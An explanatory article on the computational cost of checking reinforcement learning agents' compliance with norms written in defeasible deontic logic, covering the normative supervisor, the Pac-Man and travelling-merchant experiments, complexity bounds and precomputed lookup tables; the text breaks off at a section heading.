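# The computational cost of checking norm compliance in reinforcement learning agents, and cheaper ways to track it

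## Norms, learning agents and the supervisor that checks each action

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers train robots, autonomous vehicles and game players this way. The reward usually measures only success at a task, so a car rewarded for arriving early has no built-in reason to stop at a red light. Norm compliance checking determines whether each of the agent's actions respects the legal, social or ethical rules that apply to it. One approach is to write the rules in a formal logic and have a program derive, at every step, which actions comply. A single derivation takes little computation, but training can run to millions of steps, and a deployed agent may have to act before a slow derivation finishes.

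Much of the research on this remedy comes from Emery Neufeld and collaborators at TU Wien in Vienna, who test their methods on two small computer games.

### The learning agent

The usual model of an agent's world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability of reaching each possible next state after an action, and a numerical reward for each pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

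*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses a game called the Travelling Merchant, in which the agent is a merchant who crosses a forest, cell by cell, to reach a market. The merchant earns a reward each time it extracts wood from a tree or ore from a rock, and for each item it picks up or brings to market. Every move must take it closer to the market. Bandits attack in some cells. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by unloading its goods for the bandits, or it can try to escape, which mostly fails. Each state has true-or-false labels, such as `at_danger` (the merchant is in a dangerous cell), `attacked` or `has_ore`. The norms can refer only to these labels and to actions.

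A policy is a function that picks an action for each state. Its worth is the expected sum of the rewards it brings, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is that expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can simply take the action with the highest one in each state. Q-learning estimates these values from experience, without any prior knowledge of the probabilities. After each move from s to s′ by action a, it updates

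Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open in s′. During training the agent mostly takes the action that looks best so far and now and then a random one, to learn about options it would otherwise never try.

An episode is one complete run, here one crossing of the forest. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports that the merchant needed about 8,000 episodes to find the best route in a version of the game where escape always fails. With no norms in force, that route takes the merchant past as many resources as possible and into danger, where it fights the bandits.

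### Kinds of norm

Regulative norms, which govern conduct directly, comprise obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A prohibition of p is equivalent to an obligation of not-p, so a logic can use obligation as its only basic notion. An action is weakly permitted when nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted when a norm makes it an explicit exception to a prohibition. For example, one rule set in Neufeld's dissertation requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly and counts picking up wood as deforestation, but permits a merchant with no wood to pick some up.

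A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another in some context. For example, a rule may forbid violating patient privacy, and a constitutive norm may make accessing file X count as a violation. No prohibition mentions file X, so the breach is apparent only when the two norms are read together. Neufeld therefore defines compliance in terms of the whole normative system, which consists of the regulative norms, the constitutive norms they rely on, and some way to resolve conflicts. Norms often conflict. For instance, the law forbids speeding, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, so the system needs a way to rank one norm above the other.

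Many normative systems provide for agents breaking norms. A contrary-to-duty obligation, for example, applies once another obligation has been violated. The standard example in the literature is that one must not murder, but if one does murder, one must do it gently. Such obligations can be read in two ways. On the compensatory reading, fulfilling the secondary obligation makes up for violating the primary one, so an agent may violate the primary obligation as often as it likes if it fulfils the secondary one each time. On the sub-ideal reading, the agent must still obey the primary obligation whenever it can, and the secondary obligation applies only when it cannot. Neufeld's later experiments use the sub-ideal reading.

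Such cases are called normative deadlocks, states in which every available action violates some norm. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that follows a one-way road to a private road it may not enter. Both driving on and reversing are illegal.

The "pacifist merchant" packs most of this into three norms:

- The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- If it is in a dangerous area and under attack, it must negotiate.
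- When it is under attack, unloading its inventory counts as negotiating.

The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area on the map. It can avoid the second, but the path through it is more rewarding. A correct pacifist merchant therefore unloads its goods in the first area, where deadlock is inevitable, and goes around the second despite the lower reward. Fighting in the first area violates the contrary-to-duty obligation, and entering the second violates the primary prohibition.

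Each of the three norms concerns a single moment, so one can check a whole run by checking each state-action pair separately, without remembering earlier pairs. Norms with deadlines, such as a duty to go shopping at some point after being asked, cannot be checked this way.

### Deriving an obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its simplest system, standard deontic logic, is poorly suited to real norms. It implies that anyone obliged to mail a letter is also obliged to mail it or burn it, and it cannot consistently express strong permissions, conflicting obligations or contrary-to-duty obligations. Richer logics fix these problems, but most require a lot of computation and few have usable software. Neufeld and collaborators chose defeasible deontic logic (DDL), in which exceptions or stronger rules can override a conclusion. DDL has a working open-source theorem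 prover, SPINdle, which takes a set of facts and rules and reports whether each statement in the set follows from it.

Here is the pacifist merchant in DDL, at a moment when bandits attack in a dangerous cell and the merchant chooses to fight:

- Facts: `at_danger`, `attacked`, `fight`, and the negation of every label that does not hold.
- obl: ⇒ₒ ¬`at_danger`
- ctd: `at_danger`, `attacked` ⇒ₒ `negotiate`
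- counts-as: `attacked`, `unload` → `negotiate`

A rule's conditions are to the left of the arrow and its conclusion is to the right. The single arrow → marks a strict rule, whose conclusion always follows when its conditions hold. The double arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion follows unless something counts against it. The subscript ₒ means the rule's conclusion is an obligation rather than a fact, so the rule obl makes it obligatory not to be in danger.

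A proof in DDL is structured as an argument in three phases: proposing a rule for the conclusion, finding every rule against it, and rebutting each of those. To prove that negotiating is obligatory, the proposed rule is ctd, which applies because both of its conditions are facts. No strict rule already settles the opposite obligation, and no other rule would make *not* negotiating obligatory, so there is nothing to rebut and the obligation to negotiate holds. This result is written +∂ₒ `negotiate`, where +∂ means "defeasibly provable".

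An invented fourth norm illustrates DDL's superiority relation and defeaters. If the ore belongs to somebody else, a merchant carrying it must not bargain it away: `has_ore` ⇒ₒ ¬`negotiate`. When the merchant has ore, this rule and ctd now block each other, and the prover derives neither obligation. Adding a superiority relation that ranks ctd above the ore rule restores the obligation to negotiate. To excuse the merchant from negotiating without forbidding it to negotiate, the drafter can instead use a defeater, written ⇝, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. With `has_ore` ⇝ₒ ¬`negotiate` in place of that rule and no ranking, the obligation to negotiate disappears and no contrary obligation replaces it, which is how DDL encodes a strong permission. If ctd were a strict rule, the defeater would have no effect.

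### What counts as a violation

Under Neufeld's 2024 definition, a normative system is violated when the theory built from the state, the action and the norms proves that p is obligatory but does not prove p. In symbols, +∂ₒ p and −∂ p both hold, where −∂ p means that the attempt to prove p fails. This doesn't require a proof of not-p, so if an agent ought to buy milk, there is a violation whenever the theory doesn't prove that it bought milk.

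Under this definition, the attacked merchant commits two violations if it fights, because it is in a dangerous area (violating obl) and the theory doesn't prove that it negotiated (violating ctd). If it unloads, it commits only one, because the counts-as rule treats `unload` as `negotiate`, which fulfils ctd. Unloading therefore violates the fewest norms, but the merchant is still in a deadlock because it violates obl whatever it does.

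Earlier versions of the software used a narrower test, excluding an action only when the logic proved that the action itself was forbidden. This worked well for prohibitions but fails for an obligation that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Neufeld's example adds a norm under which singing also counts as negotiating. To reach verdicts on concrete actions, the old method would have to translate the two counts-as norms into "if negotiating is obligatory, unloading is obligatory" and "if negotiating is obligatory, singing is obligatory". The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so a duty to unload forbids singing and a duty to sing forbids unloading. The translation therefore creates a conflict that the original norms do not contain. Under the 2024 definition, `negotiate` can be proved from either action, so both pass.

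Neufeld describes this definition of violation as one of several in the deontic literature. It counts violations without weighing them by severity, so a grave violation scores the same as a trivial one.

### Why hand-written penalties fall short

Instead of using logic to check norms, a designer could subtract reward whenever the agent misbehaves. As Neufeld explains, the designer must then decide which state-action pairs to punish and how large the punishment should be. Much of the literature on "ethical" reinforcement learning leaves these decisions to a person who writes the reward function by hand. This is fine for a single norm, such as a ban on driving faster than 50 km/h in town, which takes one condition and one number.

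Interacting norms make the first question hard. The merchant earns reward by unloading at the market, and the norms also require it to unload when it is under attack, so unloading cannot carry the same penalty or bonus in every state. A designer could penalise every action except unloading when the merchant is in danger and under attack. Adding the norm about singing would make this penalty table wrong, and adding the ore rule would make it wrong in a different set of states. To fill in the table correctly, the designer would have to do the prover's work by hand, combining definitions, exceptions and priorities for every situation the labels can describe.

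The size of the penalty is a separate problem. If every non-compliant action carries the same penalty, fighting and unloading tie in the dangerous cell, and the merchant's ordinary reward then favours fighting, since a fighter keeps its goods. A larger penalty for fighting, the worse breach, makes the merchant unload only if the difference exceeds what the goods will fetch. If the goods are worth 10 at the market, for example, an extra penalty of 5 changes nothing, but one of 15 changes the decision. The contents of the bag vary from state to state, so the difference needed varies too, and the same penalties also influence which route the merchant takes before any bandit appears. Neufeld grants that graded penalties are probably reasonable in simple cases, and a patient designer could surely tune them for three norms. The objection is stronger for larger normative systems, whose effects on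 behaviour are harder to predict.

### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put a prover inside the agent's control loop. Their normative supervisor sits between the component that identifies the current state and the policy that chooses an action. They tested it on vegan Pac-Man, the arcade game with an added norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each "scared" ghost eaten. The maze holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random, and the ban lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

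At each step the supervisor receives the state and the possible actions. In Pac-Man, these are the positions of the characters, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves the walls allow. One translator turns this information into facts. Another turns the norms into DDL rules, including the constitutive norms that connect "eating a ghost" with an action Pac-Man can take. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, the prohibition on eating ghosts triggers a prohibition on moving north. Neufeld and colleagues found it quicker to generate the constitutive rules for each situation than to load every conceivable one and have SPINdle process them all.

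SPINdle then derives its conclusions, and the supervisor ignores any that don't concern a possible action. If an action is obligatory, the supervisor returns it; otherwise, it removes the forbidden actions and returns the rest. The policy picks the returned action with the highest Q-value. The learned Q-values don't change, so an operator can swap one set of norms for another without retraining.

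When no compliant action remains, the supervisor falls back on a "lesser evil" procedure. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces this procedure to a principle that the Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed in the seventh century, which is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. For each possible action, the supervisor adds the assumption that the action is obligatory and runs SPINdle again. This time it ignores the conclusions and reads the prover's log, which lists the rules that applied and the rules defeated by a conflicting fact or a stronger rule. It scores each action by subtracting the number of defeated rules from the number of applied ones, then picks the action with the highest score. A deadlock therefore takes one more prover run for every available action. The 2024 definition of violation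 lets the supervisor use a more direct criterion and choose the actions with the fewest violations.

The 2022 paper reproduces one such deadlock, with a scared ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another around the corner to the northwest. The researchers supplemented the ban with a contrary-to-duty obligation that requires Pac-Man, if it does eat a ghost, to stand still while doing so. The supervisor then recommended only Stop, because moving east or west would have violated both norms.

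Over whole games, the supervisor prevented most violations of the vegan norm. Without supervision, a policy trained to hunt scared ghosts ate an average of 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor enforcing the norm, Neufeld and colleagues measured averages of 0.023 and 0.02 over 1,000 games, while the share of games won barely changed, from 90.9 per cent to 90.7. According to the supervisor's violation reports, nearly all the remaining violations came from one kind of deadlock, in which Pac-Man was caught in a corridor between two scared ghosts.

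Another failure came from the timing of the check, not from deadlock. In a variant that protects only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved at the same moment onto a power pellet, the item that makes ghosts scared. The supervisor checked the move using facts from before the ghost became scared, so it found no violation, and Pac-Man ate the ghost.

Pac-Man is also an easy test of normative reasoning, since a simple filter could enforce a single ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the game leaves little room for meaningful ethical norms. The merchant example has a smaller map but tests more of the logic, because it includes a counts-as norm and a breach the agent can't avoid.

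The supervisor has two uses. In online compliance checking (OCC), it runs while an already trained agent acts, and the agent chooses only among the actions the supervisor returns. In norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL), it runs during training, and its verdicts become penalties in a second reward function that the agent learns alongside the first. In both cases, the basic method calls the prover at every step, even when the labels and action are the same as a moment before.

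## What one check costs and how the total grows

DDL is easy to compute with compared to other logics that handle exceptions and conflicts. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic Has Linear Complexity* (2001), Maher proved that a program can draw every conclusion of the logic underneath DDL in linear time, so a theory twice as large takes about twice as long. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2013), Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues gave a linear bound for the version with obligations and permissions, and Neufeld and colleagues rely on this bound for their supervisor. The whole system can still take a lot of computation, because the theory may be larger than one would expect from the norms and the agent needs many runs of the prover.

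### What "linear" measures

The bound refers to the size of the theory, which is the number of literal occurrences plus the number of rules. A literal is a statement or its negation, and it counts once for each place it appears. The pacifist merchant's three norms contain seven literal occurrences, so their size is 10. Neufeld's merchant game has 38 possible labels, and the theory also includes a fact stating whether each one is true or false, plus one for the chosen action, for a total of 39 facts. Most of the theory therefore describes the merchant's situation rather than the norms.

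The linear bound holds because the prover never has to try an assumption and backtrack when it leads to a contradiction. It can keep a counter of each rule's unproved conditions and an index from each literal to the rules that mention it. When it proves a literal, it looks up those rules and lowers their counters. In the merchant's case, the fact `at_danger` lowers the contrary-to-duty rule's counter from two to one, and `attacked` lowers it to zero, so the rule now applies. When the prover refutes a literal, it discards every rule that needs it. Before accepting a conclusion, it also has to wait until each rule for the opposite conclusion has been discarded or overridden by a stronger rule, which it can track with another set of counters. It crosses off each literal occurrence at most once and settles each rule at most once, so the work is proportional to the total number of literal occurrences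 and rules. Logics that require backtracking don't have this guarantee.

The linear-time bound applies to propositional theories, which have no variables, so a norm that takes one sentence in English may become many rules. "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" becomes two rules, one for each ghost. A norm about every pair of road users at a junction would need 190 rules for 20 road users, and the prover's running time grows linearly with this expanded number of rules.

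Actions cause a similar expansion. The supervisor's theory has to include the fact that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so Neufeld's translator adds a rule for each ordered pair of different actions, stating that doing the first means not doing the second. For n actions, that is n(n − 1) rules with two literals each. An agent with eight actions gets 56 such rules, with a total size of 168, more than three times the size of the merchant's facts and norms combined. With 100 actions there would be 9,900 rules. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2021 that vegan Pac-Man doesn't need these rules, because its only norm is a prohibition. Even when an agent needs them, most go unused in any one run. If the theory already states which action the agent takes, only the n − 1 rules that start from that action can fire, and a better translator could leave out the rest.

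### The Pac-Man timings

The best published timings for the supervisor come from the 2022 Pac-Man experiments, which Neufeld and colleagues ran on a laptop with a four-core Intel i5-8250U processor at 1.60 GHz and 8 GB of memory. The theories rarely had more than 50 rules. SPINdle took 1.1 ms on average to generate its conclusions during the vegan games, and 97 ms at most.

When Pac-Man had no compliant move, the "lesser evil" evaluation took 45.6 ms on average, ranging from 15 to 114 ms. The evaluation runs the prover once for each available action, and Neufeld and colleagues proved that a deadlock in the vegan game leaves Pac-Man at most three actions, including standing still. Three runs at 1.1 ms would take 3.3 ms, about a fourteenth of the measured average. The procedure also reads the prover's log and rebuilds the theory for each action, which may account for part of the difference.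 Java, the language SPINdle is written in, may also not have optimised the code yet because it runs so seldom. The paper doesn't break down the time, so the figure is better treated as a measurement of this implementation than as a property of the logic.

The 1.1 ms also excludes the time spent loading the theory and translating the prover's input and output. Neufeld and colleagues don't time these steps separately, so a full check takes longer than 1.1 ms by an unknown amount.

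Rewriting the constitutive rules for each situation keeps the theory small. The maze is a grid of 20 by 11 cells, and whether a ghost is "in range to the north" depends on where both Pac-Man and the ghost are. Covering every combination of Pac-Man's cell, direction of movement and nearby ghost position in advance would take thousands of rules, nearly all of them irrelevant at any given moment. According to Neufeld's dissertation, the reason to avoid this is that SPINdle slows down as the number of rules grows. If its run time grew in proportion, a theory of 5,000 rules would take about 100 times as long as one of 50.

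### How many runs each step needs

The number of prover runs per step depends on how a violation is defined. The original supervisor checked which actions the norms forbid in the current state. One run is enough to check every action, because the theory describes only the state and the prover derives a prohibition for each forbidden action. The supervisor needs more runs only in a deadlock.

Under the 2024 definition, the chosen action is one of the facts in the theory. To check whether unloading fulfils the duty to negotiate, the supervisor has to run the prover on a theory in which the merchant unloads. Checking fighting takes a second theory and a second run. Online compliance checking (OCC) has to compare all the available actions, so it needs one run for each. These runs give the violation count of every action, so a deadlock requires no further runs.

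During training, the supervisor checks each action after the agent has chosen it. Norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) only needs the result for that one action, so each transition from one state to the next requires one run of the prover. Neufeld points out that the same run gives both the penalty and the number of violations, so counting violations adds no further calls.

For a state with n available actions, the number of runs is:

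| Use of the prover | Ordinary step | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, original test | 1 | 1 + n |
| OCC, 2024 definition | n | n |
| Training, 2024 definition | 1 | 1 |

Neufeld's dissertation presents both versions of OCC and describes the newer one, which tests every action, as slower but able to handle more kinds of norm. How much slower depends on how often the agent is in a deadlock. If a fraction d of its steps are deadlocks, the original test needs 1 + dn runs per step on average, compared with n for the newer one. With five actions (n = 5), the newer test needs fewer runs only if more than 80 per cent of steps are deadlocks. Deadlocks were rare in Pac-Man, so switching to the 2024 definition would have required up to five times as many runs.

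Both versions still take polynomial time. Each run takes time linear in the size of the theory, and the number of actions, n, is smaller than that size, so checking one state takes at most quadratic time. The growth becomes noticeable because of the rules that stop the agent from doing two things at once. With many actions, the number of these rules grows with the square of n, and OCC under the 2024 definition processes them n times, so the work per step grows with the cube of n. Doubling the number of actions then multiplies the work per step by about eight.

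### From one run to a billion

The total time spent in the prover is

time per run × runs per step × steps per episode × number of episodes.

For Pac-Man this product is small. Pac-Man must eat 97 food pellets to win and can eat only one per move, so a game takes roughly 100 steps or more. Supervising 1,000 such games with the original test takes about 100,000 runs at 1.1 ms each, or just under two minutes of proving. If Neufeld and colleagues had also used the supervisor during the agent's 250 training games, it would have added about half a minute.

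The time adds up over longer training. A million prover runs, one after another, take about 18 minutes, and a billion take nearly 13 days. Neufeld warns that the computation can become prohibitive in applications that need thousands or even millions of training episodes. A million episodes of 100 steps would require 100 million runs, or about 31 hours.

Whether 31 hours of checking matters depends on how long training would take without it. Suppose the simulator and the learning update together take 10 microseconds per step, which is plausible for a small grid game with a table of Q-values. A 1.1 ms check then makes each step 111 times as long. In a simulator that takes 100 ms to render a street scene, the same check adds about 1 per cent. Checking took up most of the training time in Neufeld's merchant game, where replacing the prover with a table of verdicts cut training time by more than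 99 per cent.

Some learning algorithms store past transitions and learn from each one many times. If they store the verdict with each transition, the number of prover runs depends on the number of new transitions, not the number of updates. Basic Q-learning uses each transition only once, so storing the verdict this way saves no prover runs.

During training, engineers can mostly deal with the slowdown by using more processors. The result of a check depends only on the state, the action and the norms, so no check has to wait for another, and many copies of the simulator can run side by side, each with its own prover. A billion prover runs at 1.1 ms each would take about 306 hours on one core or about three hours on 100 cores, a modest expense for a company that trains large models. But the extra processors don't reduce the total computation. In the example with the fast simulator, keeping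 the original training speed would take about 111 times as many cores, nearly all of them running a theorem prover. The computation also has to be repeated whenever the designers change a norm and retrain.

### Meeting a deadline

An occasional slow check hardly matters during training, where the total time depends on the average, but it can make a deployed agent miss its deadline. A robot that must choose an action 50 times a second has 20 ms for each decision, including the time it needs to read its sensors and run its policy. The average Pac-Man check fits easily into this period, but the slowest one, at 97 ms, lasts almost five periods. The Pac-Man game pauses until the check finishes, but a car keeps moving, so the facts behind a late verdict may no longer hold.

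Rare delays also add up over long operation. At 50 decisions a second, an agent makes a million decisions in about five and a half hours, so a delay that affects one decision in a million would occur several times a day. An average is a poor guide to how often such delays happen. Neufeld and colleagues report the maximum but not how often SPINdle came near it. Someone designing a real-time system would need the whole distribution, measured on the hardware the agent will use.

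With the original test, the longest delays also tend to come when the agent most needs a good answer quickly, because the slow "lesser evil" evaluation runs only in a deadlock. Even the fastest such evaluation in the Pac-Man tests took 15 ms, three quarters of a 20 ms period, and the average one would miss the deadline. OCC under the 2024 definition spreads the computation more evenly across steps, because it does the same number of runs whether or not there is a deadlock. Five runs at the average speed take 5.5 ms, but each step now has five chances of a slow run.

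More processors help less here than in training. The supervisor can test five actions on five cores, but it must wait for the slowest run. Splitting up a single run is harder because each conclusion may depend on the one before. Even the part of DDL that uses only facts and strict rules can express inference with Horn clauses, which is a P-complete problem. Theorists don't expect any parallel algorithm to speed up such problems dramatically in every case. Adding cores therefore won't reliably cut a 97 ms run to 20 ms, and a mobile robot may not have spare cores.

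A designer could set a time limit and have the agent fall back on a default action when the prover exceeds it. But someone has to check in advance that the default is acceptable wherever the agent might use it. Stopping is sensible for a delivery robot in a corridor, but it may be illegal for a car on a motorway.

### Norms that reach beyond the present moment

All these figures concern norms about a single moment. The supervisor can also handle a few norms that depend on the past with little extra computation. In one Pac-Man variant, Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm for the first time. They added a fact, `violated`, that stays in the theory for the rest of the game, and a defeater that lifts the prohibition when the fact is present. One more fact and two short rules barely change the time of a run. However, the designer has to decide in advance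 which parts of the past to record, and Neufeld states that the supervisor cannot accommodate temporal obligations in general.

Norms about the future can be much harder to check. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen studied the problem for business processes in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance Is Hard* (2015). A business process is a plan of tasks with branches, such as the handling of an insurance claim, which a clerk may approve, reject or send back for more documents. Each route through the plan is a possible run. The obligations they studied arise when some condition holds, and the business must fulfil them before a deadline. They proved that deciding whether at least one run complies is NP-complete and that deciding whether every run complies is coNP-complete. Every known method for either kind of problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

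The difficulty comes from the number of runs. A process with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰ possible runs, slightly more than a billion. Even if a program could check a whole run in 1.1 ms, checking them one by one would take almost 14 days, and each further choice would double the time. Algorithms can often skip most of the runs, but the hardness result means nobody should expect this to work for every process.

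This doesn't make the supervisor's own task any harder. It checks one action in one state without considering what could happen later, which makes it fast but also means it can lead the agent into a deadlock. To avoid its deadlock, the self-driving car on the one-way road would have had to check at the last junction whether each turn still left a compliant route, which requires considering many possible runs. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2022 paper, where they say a mechanism for planning ahead to avoid violations would be desirable. Training with penalties is one way to provide it. The agent tries many runs and learns which early choices tend to end in violations. This gives it an estimate without an exhaustive search, but requires a large number of checks, each of which takes little computation.

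### A planner that makes the law look cheap

A recent robotics experiment reverses the usual proportions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) puts a DDL reasoner into the planner of a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green, and the cube can turn the sign green by first visiting a yellow "check-in" cell. If the cube enters the centre illegally, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires the arm to move it out.

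The arm chooses each push by planning with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible push, rather than using a trained policy that outputs the next action directly. At every step, the planner builds a tree of candidate plans up to three pushes long, executes the first push of the best plan, and starts again. Small models called probes extract the cube's position and the sign's colour from the world model's internal state, and the legal reasoner uses these readings as facts. The law-abiding version of the planner removes any push that it predicts will put the cube in an illegal position.

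Waldner and colleagues measured 16.6 ms for each legal decision and 12.5 seconds of planning for each executed push, so one decision takes about 0.13 per cent of the planning time. They don't report how many legal decisions the planner makes per push, so the total share could be higher. About 750 decisions would equal the planning time. The design may need far fewer, because a single verdict that the centre is forbidden can apply to the whole tree. Testing a candidate push against that verdict only requires comparing a predicted position with a forbidden area.

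Their reasoner is also slower than SPINdle was in Pac-Man. It encodes DDL in answer-set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a general-purpose solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Deciding whether an arbitrary program of this kind has a solution is NP-complete, but encoding DDL this way doesn't make DDL itself any harder. The experiment used only a dozen written rules, some with variables that range over the cells, which suggests that much of the 16.6 ms is fixed overhead, such as starting the solver and writing out the rules for each cell. The two timings come from different tasks and probably different machines, so the 15-fold difference is not a fair comparison of the two programs.

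For a learning agent, though, the difference would matter. At 16.6 ms each, a million checks take 4.6 hours and a billion take about 192 days. In a controller with a 20 ms deadline, an average check would leave 3.4 ms for everything else. The reasoner adds a negligible amount of time to a 12.5-second planner, but it would take up most of the running time of an agent that only looks up the best Q-value.

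Wrong information about the cube's position was a bigger problem for the robot than slow reasoning. A faster prover would save a fraction of a second per push. The law-abiding arm kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of 400 episodes. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the true positions from the simulator, this rose to 93 per cent with the same laws and planner, so better perception would prevent many of the violations. The reasoner issued 129 orders to move the cube out of the centre, and 68 were mistakes because the cube wasn't there. Treating the cube as 4 cm larger on each side, to allow for errors in prediction, raised compliance to 88.7 per cent.

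Running the reasoner live lets it handle rules that change during an episode. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule in the middle of each episode that obliged the arm to return the cube to its starting cell, and turned the sign back to white. In 152 of the 400 episodes, the cube was in the centre at that moment, in most cases with a permission that the change had just revoked. The reasoner applied the amended rules without retraining, and in 114 of the 152 cases the arm had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step. Verdicts stored before the episode would have been out of date as soon as the new rule was added.

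## Computing every verdict before training

The supervisor does a lot of redundant work. The pacifist merchant crosses many safe cells, and in each one the prover checks the same three norms and finds no violation. In 2024, Neufeld proposed avoiding this repetition with a normative filter, a table of the number of violations for each pairing of a label set with an action. A program fills in the table before training starts, and the agent then looks up each verdict instead of running the prover. This is an example of amortised checking, which means doing the slow reasoning once and reusing the result for many later decisions.

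### Building the table

The merchant game has 38 labels, but the pacifist norms mention only two of them, `at_danger` and `attacked`. The other terms in the norms are actions, such as `unload`, or conclusions the prover derives, such as `negotiate`. Each of the two labels can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Neufeld's dissertation lists eight actions for the merchant (moving in four directions, fighting, extracting a resource, picking one up and unloading), so the filter needs 4 × 8 = 32 entries.

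In plain pseudocode, the program works as follows:

```
relevant = all labels that occur in at least one rule
for each subset G of relevant:
    for each action a:
        facts = the labels in G,
                the negation of every other label,
                and the action a
        run the prover on facts + norms
        count = 0
        for each literal p in the theory:
            if p is provably obligatory and p itself is not provable:
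                count = count + 1
        filter[G, a] = count
```

The inner loop is the 2024 definition of a violation. Here are the results for three of the merchant's eight actions:

| Labels that hold | `fight` | `unload` | move east |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `attacked` only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `at_danger` only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last row describes the merchant's deadlock, in which unloading violates the fewest norms. The second row never occurs in the game, because bandits attack only in dangerous cells, but the program fills it in anyway.

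One table serves both uses of the supervisor. In norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL), the agent receives a penalty when the entry for its label set and action is above zero. In online compliance checking (OCC), the agent compares the entries for all its available actions and keeps those with the lowest number. Neufeld proves that these are exactly the actions the supervisor would have returned. The table saves more computation per step in OCC, which would otherwise need one prover run for each action.

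A finished table also lets the designer inspect the norms before any training. Suppose the designer adds the invented rule from earlier, `has_ore` ⇒ₒ ¬`negotiate`, which forbids a merchant to negotiate while carrying somebody else's ore. The filter would then show one violation for every action of a merchant that carries ore through a safe cell, even if it only walks east. The duty not to negotiate counts as violated because no rule lets the prover derive that the merchant is *not* negotiating. In training, the same mistake would appear only as a merchant that avoids ore for no apparent reason. The designer could fix it with a default rule, ⇒ ¬`negotiate`, which the strict counts-as rule overrides when the merchant unloads under attack.

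### Why the lookup gives the prover's answer

The prover receives only the labels that hold in a state, the negations of those that don't, the chosen action and the norms. If two states have the same labels and the agent takes the same action in both, the inputs are identical, so the conclusions and the number of violations are too, even if the states differ in other ways, such as the merchant's position on the map.

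This argument covers a table with a row for every set of the 38 labels, but it doesn't show that the program can ignore the 36 labels the norms don't mention. A fact can affect a conclusion only by satisfying a rule's condition or by contradicting a rule's conclusion. A label that occurs in no rule does neither, so changing it from true to false leaves every other conclusion unchanged. No rule makes such a label obligatory either, so it can't add a violation. The number of violations therefore depends only on the relevant labels and the action. The agent has to remove the irrelevant labels from its state before each lookup, a step that Neufeld's formula for the lookup leaves implicit.

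The argument requires the norms and their priorities to stay the same from one state to the next. In Pac-Man they didn't, because the supervisor rewrote the constitutive rules for each situation. A filter for Pac-Man would need a fixed set of rules, with labels for the circumstances those rules depend on. For example, each of the two ghosts could have four labels for whether it is in range to the north, south, east or west, and a fifth for whether it is scared. That makes ten labels, regardless of the size of the maze.

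### The merchant experiment

Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant for between 500 and 3,000 episodes, first with the live supervisor and then with the filter. The training times below are as published. The last two columns include the 484 ms it took to build the filter, which Neufeld's percentages leave out.

| Episodes | Supervisor (ms) | Filter (ms) | Filter plus build (ms) | Saving with build |
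|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 | 487.34 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 | 490.87 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 | 504.85 | 89% |

Excluding build time, the filter reduced training time by about 99.54 per cent on average. Over 500 episodes it saved 729.28 ms, or about 1.46 ms per episode, so it would take about 332 episodes to make up for the 484 ms build time. Training for longer, or training several agents under the same norms, brings the overall saving closer to 99.54 per cent.

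The absolute times are hard to reconcile. Training with the supervisor took about 1.5 ms per episode, although the prover has to run at every step. SPINdle averaged 1.1 ms per run in Pac-Man, so 1.5 ms would be enough for only one step. Computing the 32 entries before training took 484 ms, or about 15 ms per entry. If runs took equally long before and during training, the filter would save the time spent building it after 32 steps, which should take the merchant a few episodes rather than 332.

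Prover startup may account for some of the 484 ms, and the program may use more rules and labels than the paper's three norms, but neither would explain how a whole episode of checks fits into 1.5 ms. The numbers would be more consistent if the training times were in seconds. An episode would then take 1.5 seconds, enough for about 100 runs at 15 ms each, and the filter would save as much time as it took to build during the first episode. However, Neufeld's text also gives the difference as 729.28 ms, so the wrong unit would have to appear in both the text and the column heading.

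Training with the supervisor took about 218 times as long as training with the filter. This ratio is safer to rely on than the times themselves, because it is the same in any unit, provided that both columns use the same one. It is this large because the rest of each step in this game takes only a few table lookups and additions. A slower simulator would make the ratio smaller.

Neufeld timed only training. For a deployed agent with a deadline, the filter's main advantage would probably be its predictable speed. Looking up a verdict in a small table takes roughly the same time in every situation, so the agent would avoid the occasional 97 ms prover run and the slow evaluations in deadlocks.

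### How fast the table grows

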